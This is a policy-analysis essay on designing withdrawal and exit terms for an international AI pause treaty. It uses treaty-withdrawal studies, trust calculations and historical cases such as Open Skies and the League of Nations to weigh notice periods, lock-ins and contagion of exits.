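In an experiment he describes, players faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting (not cooperating) but all do better if everyone cooperates. They could also quit for a fixed payment. Defectors quit more often than cooperators, although the researchers had expected the opposite because cooperators earned less by staying. The researchers attributed the result to the cooperators' concern for the group. If states behaved similarly, easy exit would mainly remove parties that would have cheated anyway. But a player who quit was no longer affected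 by what the others did, whereas a state that leaves an AI pause still affects everyone who stays.

The legal scholar John Setear, writing about the ozone treaties, argued that an outright ban on exit is presumably best. Helfer replies that a ban makes sense once all the affected states have joined, but that Setear ignores how it affects their decision to join.

Helfer's own answer depends on whether a state that leaves keeps the treaty's benefits. A state that leaves a trade agreement loses its access to the other members' markets, so a generous exit clause does little harm. A state that leaves an environmental treaty still gets the cleaner air. For treaties of this second kind that have few members, Helfer suggests requiring every state to ratify and then barring exit. The five states around the Caspian Sea did this in a 2003 convention on its marine environment, after removing an exit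 clause from an early draft. The main benefit of an AI pause is also hard to withhold from a state that leaves, which counts against easy exit. But the Caspian treaty is a framework convention, a type that usually leaves the most demanding obligations to later agreements, so it was probably easier to accept without an exit than a compute limit would be.

### How much trust a party needs to join

Easy exit can make joining more appealing by limiting what a party loses if the others don't comply. Suppose a party gains G from the pause if the others comply, loses L before it can leave if they don't, and gets 0 if it stays out. If it assigns probability q to the others complying, the expected value of joining is qG − (1 − q)L, so it should join if q is at least L/(G + L).

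Suppose G is 8, as in the earlier example, and the party loses 1 for every month it is bound while another party trains.

| Months before a betrayed party can get out | Loss (L) | Trust needed to join |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11% |
| 4 | 4 | 33% |
| 12 | 12 | 60% |
| 24 | 24 | 75% |
| 60 | 60 | 88% |

A government that sees an even chance that the others will honor the agreement would join on the four-month terms but not the twelve-month ones. This is the strongest argument for easy exit, and it matters most for rivals with little reason to trust each other.

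The months in the table run from the day the other party starts training, not from the day the betrayed party gives notice. If inspectors take five months to discover the training and the notice period is four months, the loss is 9 and the party needs trust of 53 percent. Faster detection would therefore make joining safer, just as a shorter notice period would.

### When easier exit reduces trust

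So far the calculation treats trust as fixed. But if A can leave in four months, so can B, and A should take that into account. Suppose A's trust is 80 percent when everyone is locked in for 24 months, which makes joining worth 1.6 to A. A four-month exit would raise that value to 5.6 if trust stayed the same. If the easier exit reduces A's trust to 47 percent, the value falls back to 1.6. Below 33 percent, A wouldn't join.

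| Trust with a 24-month lock-in | Value of joining | Trust at which a four-month exit is no better |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | 33% |
| 80% | 1.6 | 47% |
| 90% | 4.8 | 73% |
| 95% | 6.4 | 87% |

The more the parties trust each other under the strict terms, the smaller the drop in trust needed to cancel the benefit of easier exit. Parties that already trust each other hardly need the protection of a quick way out, and the loss of trust it causes can easily outweigh that protection.

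Small drops in each party's reliability can also add up to a large drop in A's trust in the group. Suppose A needs all four other parties to comply, and under the strict terms each has an independent 95 percent chance of doing so. A's trust in the group is then about 81 percent. If easier exit lowers each party's reliability to just under 84 percent, A's trust in the group falls to about 50 percent, and the four-month exit is worth no more to A than the 24-month lock-in.

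Easier exit could also raise trust. A government that can leave lawfully has less reason to cheat in secret, and secret cheating would give the others less warning than a lawful withdrawal. Nobody has measured how large either effect would be in an AI pause.

A betrayed party needs a quick release when another party defects, not the right to leave at will. If withdrawal normally takes 24 months but a confirmed defection frees the other parties within four months, the trust needed is still 33 percent, and B gets no easier way to leave for its own reasons. This seems clearly better than a short notice period for everyone, as long as the parties can prove a defection quickly. If proof takes another year, the loss rises to 16 and the trust needed to 67 percent.

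### What studies of real treaties show

Most research on whether exit terms attract members is indirect. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, examined international organizations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those that decide by majority or weighted voting than in those that require unanimity.

One model has two groups of states, a core that can win votes and a weaker group that cannot. Both expect to benefit when they join, but the core can later adopt policies that help itself at the weaker group's expense. If the weaker states can leave freely, the core has to keep them at least as well off as they would be outside. Weak states should therefore demand an exit right before joining an organization that can outvote them. According to Daßler and colleagues, the countries of eastern Europe did so when they negotiated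 their entry into the European Union.

The finding is consistent with the claim that exit rights attract members, but doesn't establish it, because the study measures which organizations have exit clauses, not whether any state would have stayed out without one. The finding does suggest that C, D and E would insist on an exit right if A and B could lower the compute limit over their objections. A veto over changes to the limit might satisfy them instead of an exit right.

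Exit terms also reflect how much the parties trusted each other. Huikuri and Shim coded 2,536 treaties in which two countries protect each other's investors. When a democracy supplied the capital, the treaty tended to bind both parties for longer if the other country was less democratic. The researchers found no such pattern when an autocracy supplied the capital. They reason that democracies want flexibility but give some of it up to bind a partner they trust less.

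Simple comparisons of strict and lenient treaties can mislead because governments may choose strict terms for partners they distrust. Strict treaties may then have more trouble even if their terms help, and lenient ones may look stable only because friendly governments signed them.

The problem affects a result that seems to count against lock-in. Wu's *Strategized Exit* (2024) studied 473 investment treaties involving 112 countries over 50 years. Many had tails, clauses that protect existing investments for years after a country leaves. Countries receiving investment were more likely to leave unilaterally when the tail was longer, especially if their economic growth was declining.

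Wu's explanation is that they used the departure to bargain. The tail doesn't cover new investments, so the other government has a reason to negotiate a replacement. For example, Indonesia ended its treaty with Singapore in 2016, which activated a ten-year tail, and the two countries signed a new treaty in 2018. But long tails may simply be more common in treaties with governments that were always likely to leave. The study shows a correlation, and the bargaining incentive would not carry over directly to an AI pause, where the parties have no new investors to protect. Still, the study suggests that a duty lasting beyond exit doesn't necessarily discourage exit.

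The claim that easy exit brings in more members rests mainly on theory. A convincing test would compare similar treaties whose exit terms differed for reasons unrelated to trust, and none of these three studies does that.

### Experiments on contributions that can be taken back

Laboratory experiments can separate cause from correlation, because the researchers decide who plays under which rules. A pause with easy exit resembles a common fund whose members can take their contributions back, while a pause with a strict lock-in resembles a fund whose members can't.

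Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2014), in *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments*, compared reversible and irreversible contributions in theory. The best stable outcome with irreversible contributions approaches the efficient level as the players become more patient, whereas reversible contributions lead to a range of stable outcomes, all inefficient.

One member's contribution changes what the others do next. If a member of a group of five adds 10 units to a fund that allows withdrawals, and the other four each respond by taking out 2, the fund grows by only 2. Each member can foresee this and so has less reason to contribute. If nobody can take anything out, the most the others can do in response is stop adding.

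Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey also tested this in the laboratory, in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (2016). Groups of three or five players received an endowment in every period and divided it between private use and a common stock. The stock never wore out and paid every player in each period, though each additional unit was worth less than the one before. Two of the four treatments let each player withdraw up to an equal share of the stock, while the other two allowed no withdrawals.

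Groups contributed significantly more when they couldn't withdraw their contributions. When they could, they invested heavily at first and then withdrew, so the stock gradually declined. With irreversible contributions, they invested less over time but kept adding to the stock. Under both rules, the stock grew too slowly and stayed below the efficient level, so preventing withdrawal reduced free riding but didn't eliminate it.

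The opposite result was also possible in theory. If players can take contributions back, they can threaten to do so when somebody cheats, and a good enough system of threats and rewards could support full cooperation. A conditional pause is supposed to work this way. But the players apparently made little use of such threats. Average contributions were the same at many levels of the stock in a separate one-period version, with the same incentives but no chance to retaliate later.

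Five governments may be better than students at using threats to sustain cooperation. Battaglini and colleagues mention a related experiment in which players seemed able to do this when they had two possible actions, but not when they had three. A pause with one clear limit might therefore be easier to enforce by retaliation than one with many permitted levels of training.

These experiments are evidence for only the second half of Helfer's trade-off. Every player was in the group from the start, so nobody could respond to strict terms by refusing to join. The comparison with AI is also loose, because a government that pauses this month has to decide again next month, which is unlike adding to a lasting stock. Giving up chips permanently is a closer match to an irreversible contribution.

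### Charging a price for leaving

An agreement can allow exit but impose consequences for it. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) studies escape clauses, which let a country suspend some of its obligations without breaking or leaving the agreement. Under the main world trade agreement, for instance, a country that shields an injured industry from imports must compensate the exporting country or accept equivalent retaliation.

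In their model, two identical countries first agree on the penalty for escape and then trade with each other repeatedly. In each period, an unforeseen shock may increase domestic pressure to raise tariffs. The government compares the penalty with what it would gain by giving in, and with the value of future cooperation.

Suppose future cooperation is worth 10 to a government and using the escape clause costs 4. If the government would gain 3 by raising tariffs, it complies. If it would gain 7, it pays the 4, raises tariffs for a while and then returns to the agreement. If the price were 12 and the gain 15, it would break the agreement for good, because losing the 10 is better than paying 12. At a price of 1, it would use the clause for almost any gain. The best price is high enough to deter ordinary temptations and low enough that a government under severe pressure pays it instead of leaving.

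According to Rosendorff and Milner, escape clauses also make agreements easier to reach. Parties bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time, and being able to depart from those terms temporarily lowers the stakes. They support this with illustrations, noting for example that the United States, Canada, Australia and the European Union are the main users of such clauses, but leave systematic tests to others.

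The theory only partly fits an AI pause. When a country lowers its tariffs again, its trading partners recover much of what they lost, but D would still have its new model when it returned to the pause. An escape clause could perhaps allow one supervised training run for a stated defensive purpose, provided that D pays and later deletes the model. A general right to resume training would be much riskier.

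An exit burden heavy enough to deter D also hurts a party that leaves because another party defected. If a four-month exit adds 5 to the possible loss, that loss rises from 4 to 9, and the trust needed to join rises from 33 to 53 percent. The treaty should therefore waive the burden for a party responding to a confirmed defection.

Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal conjectured that agreements become more flexible as uncertainty increases. The high uncertainty about AI therefore suggests lenient terms for the pause, but the strong incentive to defect suggests strict ones. The parties could satisfy both by making the compute limit flexible and membership less so, for example by reviewing the limit every six months while keeping withdrawal slow. This follows Huikuri and Shim's distinction between flexible terms and easy exit, since a state can stay locked into an agreement whose terms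 change.

### Fixed terms and a first period without exit

A fixed term limits how long a party can be stuck. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties can't agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it. He also includes a right to withdraw on short notice. Without that right, a party would need trust of 88 percent to sign, because it could be betrayed on the first day and still be bound for 60 months.

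A series of one-year terms would need only 60 percent each time, and expiry gives nobody a legal head start. But one-year terms bring back Helfer's problem of weak investment in compliance, because few companies would convert a data center for a restriction that might end in months. Opponents of the pause could also lobby against renewal every year. If renewal needs everyone's consent, a single government can end the pause by refusing. Finke suggests that a designated group of parties could approve the move to the next phase if unanimity looks unlikely, and the same rule could apply to renewal.

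Another substitute is an initial period when parties cannot withdraw. Some of the investment treaties in Huikuri and Shim's data barred exit for five years, and others for several decades. If a pause agreement barred exit for the first year and required six months' notice after that, a party would need trust of 69 percent at signing but only 43 percent after the first year.

A long notice period from the start requires the most trust when the parties have the least evidence about each other. Rivals might do better with two months' notice at first and a longer period after a year of successful inspections. However, a state could then join, see how the others' inspections work and leave before committing itself to much.

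| Terms | Longest a betrayed party stays bound | Trust needed at signing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months' notice | 4 months | 33% | Every party can leave this easily |
| 24 months' notice, but release within four months of a defection | 4 months | 33% | Depends on quick proof |
| Four months' notice at a price of 5 | 4 months | 53%, or 33% if waived after a defection | The price must be hard to avoid |
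| One-year terms, no withdrawal | 12 months | 60% | The pause ends if renewal fails |
| One year without exit, then six months' notice | 18 months | 69% | Demands most trust at the start |
| Five-year term, no withdrawal | 60 months | 88% | Distrustful rivals won't sign |

For a pause between rivals, the most promising approach seems to be to make ordinary withdrawal slow but release the other parties quickly if one defects. This protects a betrayed party as well as easy exit would, without letting a party leave quickly just because it has changed its mind.

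### If a lost lead cannot be recovered

These figures assume that each month of delay does the same harm. In AI, a rival that trains alone for a short time might gain an advantage that nobody can reverse. Suppose this happens after two months and adds 100 to the betrayed party's loss. Joining then requires trust of 93 percent with a four-month exit and 94 percent with a 24-month lock-in. Easy exit hardly helps because the damage is done before anyone can use it. If trust is 95 percent under the lock-in, a drop to 94 percent under the easier exit is enough to make the easier exit worse.

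The result is different if the danger builds up gradually. Suppose each month of unmatched training brings a 3 percent chance of the same loss. The trust needed is then about 66 percent with a four-month exit and 90 percent with a 24-month lock-in, so a quick exit is valuable. A government would need to know which situation it was in, but probably couldn't know in advance.

A's seven-month lead would still give it some protection. B has no such protection, so it has more reason to fear that the first few months will decide the outcome.

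The calculation also changes for governments that fear the race itself, because staying out isn't safe for them either. If such a government values a race at −20 and a successful pause at 8, it gains 28 from the pause. Even with a 24-month lock-in, it needs trust of only 46 percent to join. This may be why Scher and colleagues can propose such severe exit terms. Under their draft, a betrayed party could leave only by giving up its chips, so its loss wouldn't end with the notice period. Only a government that saw a very large benefit in the pause, or trusted the coalition to stop the defector, would accept those terms.

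Where the first few months matter most, slowing a defector protects the other parties better than letting them leave faster. Suppose every party has disabled its large clusters and needs eight months to rebuild them. If inspectors notice A rebuilding within a month and B may start rebuilding at once, B falls about one month behind, provided its notice period ends before its clusters are ready. That is less than the two months in which A could gain a permanent advantage, and in the original calculation it lowers the trust B needs to 11 percent.

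## Whether one withdrawal leads to others

Under any exit terms, each party has to guess how the others will react when one leaves. The pause can survive a single departure if the others usually stay, but if they usually follow, every party depends on the least committed one. States have withdrawn from treaties and international organizations several hundred times since 1914, though few of those withdrawals resemble an exit from an AI pause.

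### How often states leave

States rarely leave multilateral treaties. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, examined every multilateral treaty in the United Nations' treaty series and counted 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties from 1945 to 2010. Over the same period there were only 572 unilateral exits, in which one state left while others remained bound. This is about one exit for every 130 ratifications.

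The exits clustered in a small number of treaties. Schmidt bases his analysis on 222 "initial" exits, apparently the first from each treaty, so more than 90 percent of the treaties had no exits. The other 350 exits came from treaties that at least one member had already left. If the 572 exits had been spread randomly across the treaties, about 510 treaties would have lost a member. The clustering could be due to contagion, or more simply to some treaties having many more members than others and some becoming outdated.

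International organizations have a similar record. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, and find no increase in recent years. The withdrawals involved 127 countries and 90 organizations, according to Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*. In a typical year, about 2 percent of countries withdrew from an organization. Threats to leave are much more common, and by some calculations about 90 percent of them are not carried out.

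The earlier example of accidental departures looks pessimistic compared with these figures. If each party's yearly risk of leaving were 2 percent instead of 5, a pause that needed all five parties would have a 60 percent chance of lasting five years, not 28 percent. The 2 percent figure covers withdrawals from every organization a country belongs to, so it is high for a single agreement. But few of those organizations asked their members to give up anything as valuable as frontier AI, so parties would probably be more tempted to leave a pause.

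### Do organizations survive a departure?

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) tracks 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014. It counts an organization as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat. By that definition, 136 died, and the average risk of death was 0.7 percent a year.

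The study used a survival model to estimate how a member's announcement that it would leave changed the risk that an organization of a given age would die the following year. The model adjusts for other differences between organizations, such as size, region and purpose. The table converts the published coefficients into multiples of the normal risk, with 95 percent uncertainty ranges.

| Who announced a withdrawal | Risk of death compared with no withdrawal | Range consistent with the data |
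|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 times | 0.4 to 6.4 times |
| A third of the members | 2 times | 0.3 to 12 times |
| A founding member | 5 times | 1.4 to 20 times |
| An economically powerful member | Close to zero | Too few deaths to say |

The first two results are not statistically significant, and the data can't rule out that a single exit makes an organization's death six times as likely, or that it makes death less likely. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas read too much into the lack of significance when they take it as support for their view that ordinary withdrawals don't endanger an organization. The simple counts are more reassuring. Only about 13 percent of withdrawals preceded the organization's death, often by many years, and only 7 percent of the deaths came after a withdrawal. In 40 percent of cases, the departing member later rejoined.

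*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier version of the study, found that an organization's risk of death was about three times as high when a third of its members left. That result was statistically significant, but it did not hold in the published article. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had made several changes in between, one of which matters a good deal for an AI pause. They dropped two very small organizations in which the exits and the death were practically the same event. In 1979 Iran, Pakistan and Turkey left CENTO, a Cold War alliance, and Britain was the only remaining member. In 2006 Venezuela left the G3, whose other members were Colombia and Mexico.

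The study reasonably excluded three-member organizations that lost a member, because such a group ceases to exist by definition, which doesn't show whether withdrawals cause organizations to collapse. But its reassuring result comes mostly from organizations large enough to lose a member and continue. A pause among five AI powers would have more in common with CENTO than with the International Monetary Fund, which lost Poland, Cuba and Indonesia during the Cold War with little effect.

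### The surprising result about powerful states

Organizations seemed more likely to survive when an economically powerful state left (last row of the table). This finding has attracted the most interest. A state counted as powerful if its economy was in the top 20 percent or among the three largest in the organization. Of the 51 organizations that lost such a member, 44 survived and five died.

They suggest two reasons, that states may return and that organizations may reform. The United States withdrew from 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011. All of them survived, and it rejoined six. It announced its departure from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 1983 and came back in 2003, after the agency had cut its budget and changed how it hired staff. South Africa left several agencies under apartheid and rejoined them in the 1990s, though the agencies had not reformed. The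 remaining members may also have found it easier to work together without a government that disagreed with them.

All of this is plausible, but the statistical result adds little support. The estimate is so close to zero that almost certainly no organization died in the year after a powerful member announced its exit. But there were only about 100 such exits. At the normal death rate of 0.7 percent a year, fewer than one death would be expected among them, and there would be a roughly even chance of seeing none even if the exits had no effect.

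Three of the five organizations that collapsed some years after a withdrawal dealt in commodities, a field in which members often agreed to limit what they produced or sold, so they resemble an AI pause more than most of the others do. Australia, which mined 30 percent of the world's bauxite (the ore of aluminum), announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association. The association then ran short of money and influence, and by 1997 it was defunct. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that governments were turning against managed markets at the time, so Australia's exit may have been a symptom of the association's decline as much as its cause.

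The result for founding members is less comforting for a pause, since every state that helped to start it would be a founder. It also rests on little evidence, because the study includes only 74 exits by founders, and five times the normal risk would mean that two or three organizations dissolved within a year. Both this result and the one for powerful states are no longer statistically significant when the researchers date an exit from the day it took effect instead of the day it was announced.

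The study's definition of survival is also easy to meet. An AI pause would count as surviving if its secretariat stayed open and its members met once a decade, even if all of them had resumed training. The researchers acknowledge that an organization may survive as a "zombie" and leave that question to later work.

### Contagion, shared grievances and deterrence

In 2019, the same two authors named contagion as one of the main factors behind withdrawals, along with a growing difference between a state's preferences and those of its partners. Their 2026 brief says that one exit does not usually prompt others. The two statements are compatible because most departures involve one country and one organization, but others are more likely to leave when the departing state is economically or politically powerful.

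The history of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) shows how hard it is to predict whether one withdrawal will lead to others. The United States, which provided a quarter of the budget, announced its exit in 1995. UNIDO cut its staff and reorganized, Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. Britain, a smaller contributor than the United States, left in 2012, and eight more states left over the next five years, including France, Belgium and Denmark.

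Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas offer two explanations for a chain of withdrawals. A leading member's departure may leave the remaining members with greater burdens and smaller benefits, which would be contagion in the strict sense. Or the states may already have shared a complaint, and one of them acted on it first. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the dates of withdrawal alone.

Shared complaints explain some clusters of withdrawals. When the International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to halt commercial whaling, Canada and several other members left because they objected to the decision, not because one of them had left first. Between 1949 and 1952, the Soviet Union and its allies left several global organizations as the Cold War set in.

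A withdrawal can also discourage others from leaving. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, support for the Union rose in other member states, whose voters could watch Britain's trade and investment suffer. Research on the Brexit negotiations suggests that leaving becomes more attractive when the remaining members accommodate the leaver. In an AI pause, a withdrawal could instead encourage others to leave. Britain visibly lost privileged access to a market, but if D left the pause, the first thing the others saw might be a better AI model, and C would learn that leaving is beneficial.

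### Four cases

In each of the following cases, the question is whether other states reacted to the departure itself or to something that threatened them all.

The Paris climate agreement is the usual example of resilience to a withdrawal. When Donald Trump announced the first American exit in 2017, the chair of the Least Developed Countries Group called it a "betrayal", and other parties reaffirmed their commitment. No other member appears to have left after that announcement or after the second American notice in 2025. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements will the public follow*, expects the agreement to continue and considers withdrawal cascades unlikely. She argues that a leader's announcement mainly sways that leader's own supporters and leaves public support for cooperation elsewhere largely intact.

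But Paris was an easy test, because members set their own targets and could lower them without leaving. Under a common compute limit, a state that wanted a looser limit would have to leave, cheat or persuade the others to agree to one.

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights. Russia could then no longer fly over the United States, while America's allies could still fly over Russia. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their images to Washington, was not satisfied with the answers, and left in December 2021. The other 32 members stayed. Russia may have wanted to leave anyway, but the American exit had removed much of what it got from the treaty. The European members lost much less, because they had never relied on the treaty to watch the United States.

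In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines. All five border Russia, which never joined the convention and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. The defense ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving in March, and Finland, which had already been reviewing its membership, declared its intention to leave in April. No member had left before them, so they were mainly responding to Russia rather than to another member's withdrawal. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay, so the shared threat didn't make withdrawal inevitable. Most of the convention's more than 160 members are far from Russia and had no comparable reason to leave.

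People fear a repeat of the League of Nations, which had 58 members at its height and 23 when it was dissolved in April 1946. Japan and Germany gave notice in 1933 and Italy in 1937, each after its own quarrel with the League or its members. Japan's was over its conquest of Manchuria, and Italy's was over sanctions for invading Ethiopia. Helfer notes that by leaving, these states escaped even the mild sanctions the League had tried to impose. The League's founding treaty required two years' notice, longer than almost any agreement requires today, but this did not stop states from leaving.

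It is hard to say that each withdrawal simply caused the next, because the three powers were expansionist before any of them left, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute the wave of exits in the late 1930s to the approach of war. Still, each unpunished departure probably made the next one look safer. The experience helps explain why the United Nations Charter has no withdrawal clause.

| Case | Did others leave? | Reaction to the leaver or to a shared threat? |
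|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Apparently not | Neither, since members could stay at little cost |
| Open Skies | Russia did, and 32 members stayed | Mainly to the leaver, whose exit made the treaty one-sided |
| Landmine ban | Five states left almost together | Mainly to a threat from an outsider |
| League of Nations | Many did, over more than a decade | Mainly to the breakdown of peace, with some encouragement from earlier exits |

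Open Skies seems the closest precedent for a pause between rivals, because the state that followed the first one out was its main competitor. The same was true when Russia suspended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in response to the United States. The landmine exits suggest how members might react to Finke's outsider. If a state outside the pause came close to frontier AI, the members that felt most exposed to it might leave within weeks of one another, and a clause designed to stop others from copying the first leaver would be of little use.

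### What former partners do to a leaver

States that stay may punish a leaver in other ways. Schmidt compared how often the treaty's other members entered into new agreements with a leaver before and after its exit, then did the same for states outside the treaty. If an exit only reflected a change in the leaver's foreign policy, both groups should have been affected alike. He found that former treaty partners ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the leaver over the following seven years, while non-members showed no significant change.

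Schmidt attributes the difference to experience. Every government knows about the exit, but only the treaty's remaining members have had a commitment to them broken and must live with the consequences. His example is France's 1966 withdrawal from the NATO agreement governing allied forces on French soil, which angered the allies even though they knew of the plans beforehand. The effect is larger when an exit attracts more public attention, and after exits from security and economic treaties it extends to agreements on other subjects.

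The reaction to an exit from an AI pause would probably be stronger than average, because the exit would be conspicuous and would concern both security and the economy. But the average reaction is small. If D would otherwise have entered into 50 agreements with A over seven years, it would enter into 46. Losing four treaties would hardly deter a government that expected a lasting lead in AI. The result also suggests that the diplomatic damage grows with the number of members. If the pause had five parties, D would strain its relations with the other four and could carry on as before with everyone else.

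When a state leaves a treaty, the others tend to defend it in public, and Schmidt argues that such pledges strengthen their commitment. The remaining parties to the Iran nuclear deal, including Iran, did this after the United States left in 2018, but Iran still began to abandon its limits a year later. Public pledges may delay a second withdrawal, but they don't restore a benefit lost in the first.

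### Would the others follow in an AI pause?

MIRI's drafters fear that if one state left to race, others would follow. Most of the evidence above suggests otherwise, but in most of those cases the departure left the other members' reasons for cooperating largely intact. When the United States left the World Health Organization, for example, no other member needed to leave in self-defense.

According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the state that leaves an agreement tends to be one whose preferences have drifted away from those of the rest. The remaining members therefore agree with one another more than before, and a smaller group also finds it easier to cooperate, so one withdrawal may not lead to others. This could well describe an AI pause that E left because a new government there resented the inspections, but it doesn't fit a pause that B left because it wanted to overtake A.

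How far a departure spreads can depend on one member. Suppose D leaves the pause to train. C will resume training once one other state is training, B once two are, A once three are and E once four are. D's exit then ends the whole pause, one state after another. But if C would wait until two others were training, nobody follows D, even though the thresholds for A, B and E are unchanged. Averages over hundreds of organizations can't show which of these situations a particular pause is in, and the governments involved might not know either.

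Parties might also act on what they expect rather than on what has happened. C may be willing to tolerate D's training but leave because it thinks B won't tolerate it. For the same reason, an empty threat could do damage. History suggests that D's threat to leave would most likely be a bargaining move, but if C responded by reassembling its chips, B would have to decide what C's preparations meant.

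Whether one withdrawal leads to others depends largely on why the members are holding back. Japan announced in 2018 that it would leave the whaling commission, which freed it to resume commercial whaling. The countries opposed to whaling stayed, since they had no wish to hunt whales whatever Japan did. Similarly, if governments fear frontier training itself, D's race gives them no reason to start their own. Governments that pause only because their rivals do are more like Russia, which left the Open Skies Treaty after the United States did. MIRI's worry therefore applies least to a coalition that shares its view of the danger, and most to the mixed coalition that its draft is meant to attract.

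That reassurance is limited. If one country racing ahead can undo the pause's benefit for everyone, the members who stay are protecting very little, and even a government that dreads the technology may decide to build it rather than leave it to D. The anti-whaling states never faced that choice, because Japan's catch did not threaten them.

A second withdrawal would be especially damaging to an AI pause because so few parties matter. Open Skies could lose its two most important members and still serve the other 32, who wanted to keep flying over one another. If the two most important parties left an AI pause, the rest could keep their promises for years without slowing frontier development much. The agreement would survive legally, but it would have stopped serving its members' purpose when the second party left.

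Past chains of withdrawals were also slow. The one at UNIDO took five years, and Russia left the Open Skies Treaty 13 months after the United States. The organizations that recovered used such intervals to cut budgets, change policies or persuade the departing state to return. In an AI pause whose members had kept their chips in place, the second state might need to decide within weeks whether to follow, before any negotiations took place.

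The notice period is the natural time to try to persuade a member to stay. In 2018 Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, the body that coordinates international mail. The other members agreed to terms that lowered American costs, and he withdrew the notice before it took effect. The members of an AI pause could offer D something similar, such as a larger share of the supervised computing power or a faster review of the limit. But C would see that D had gained by giving notice, and might give notice too.
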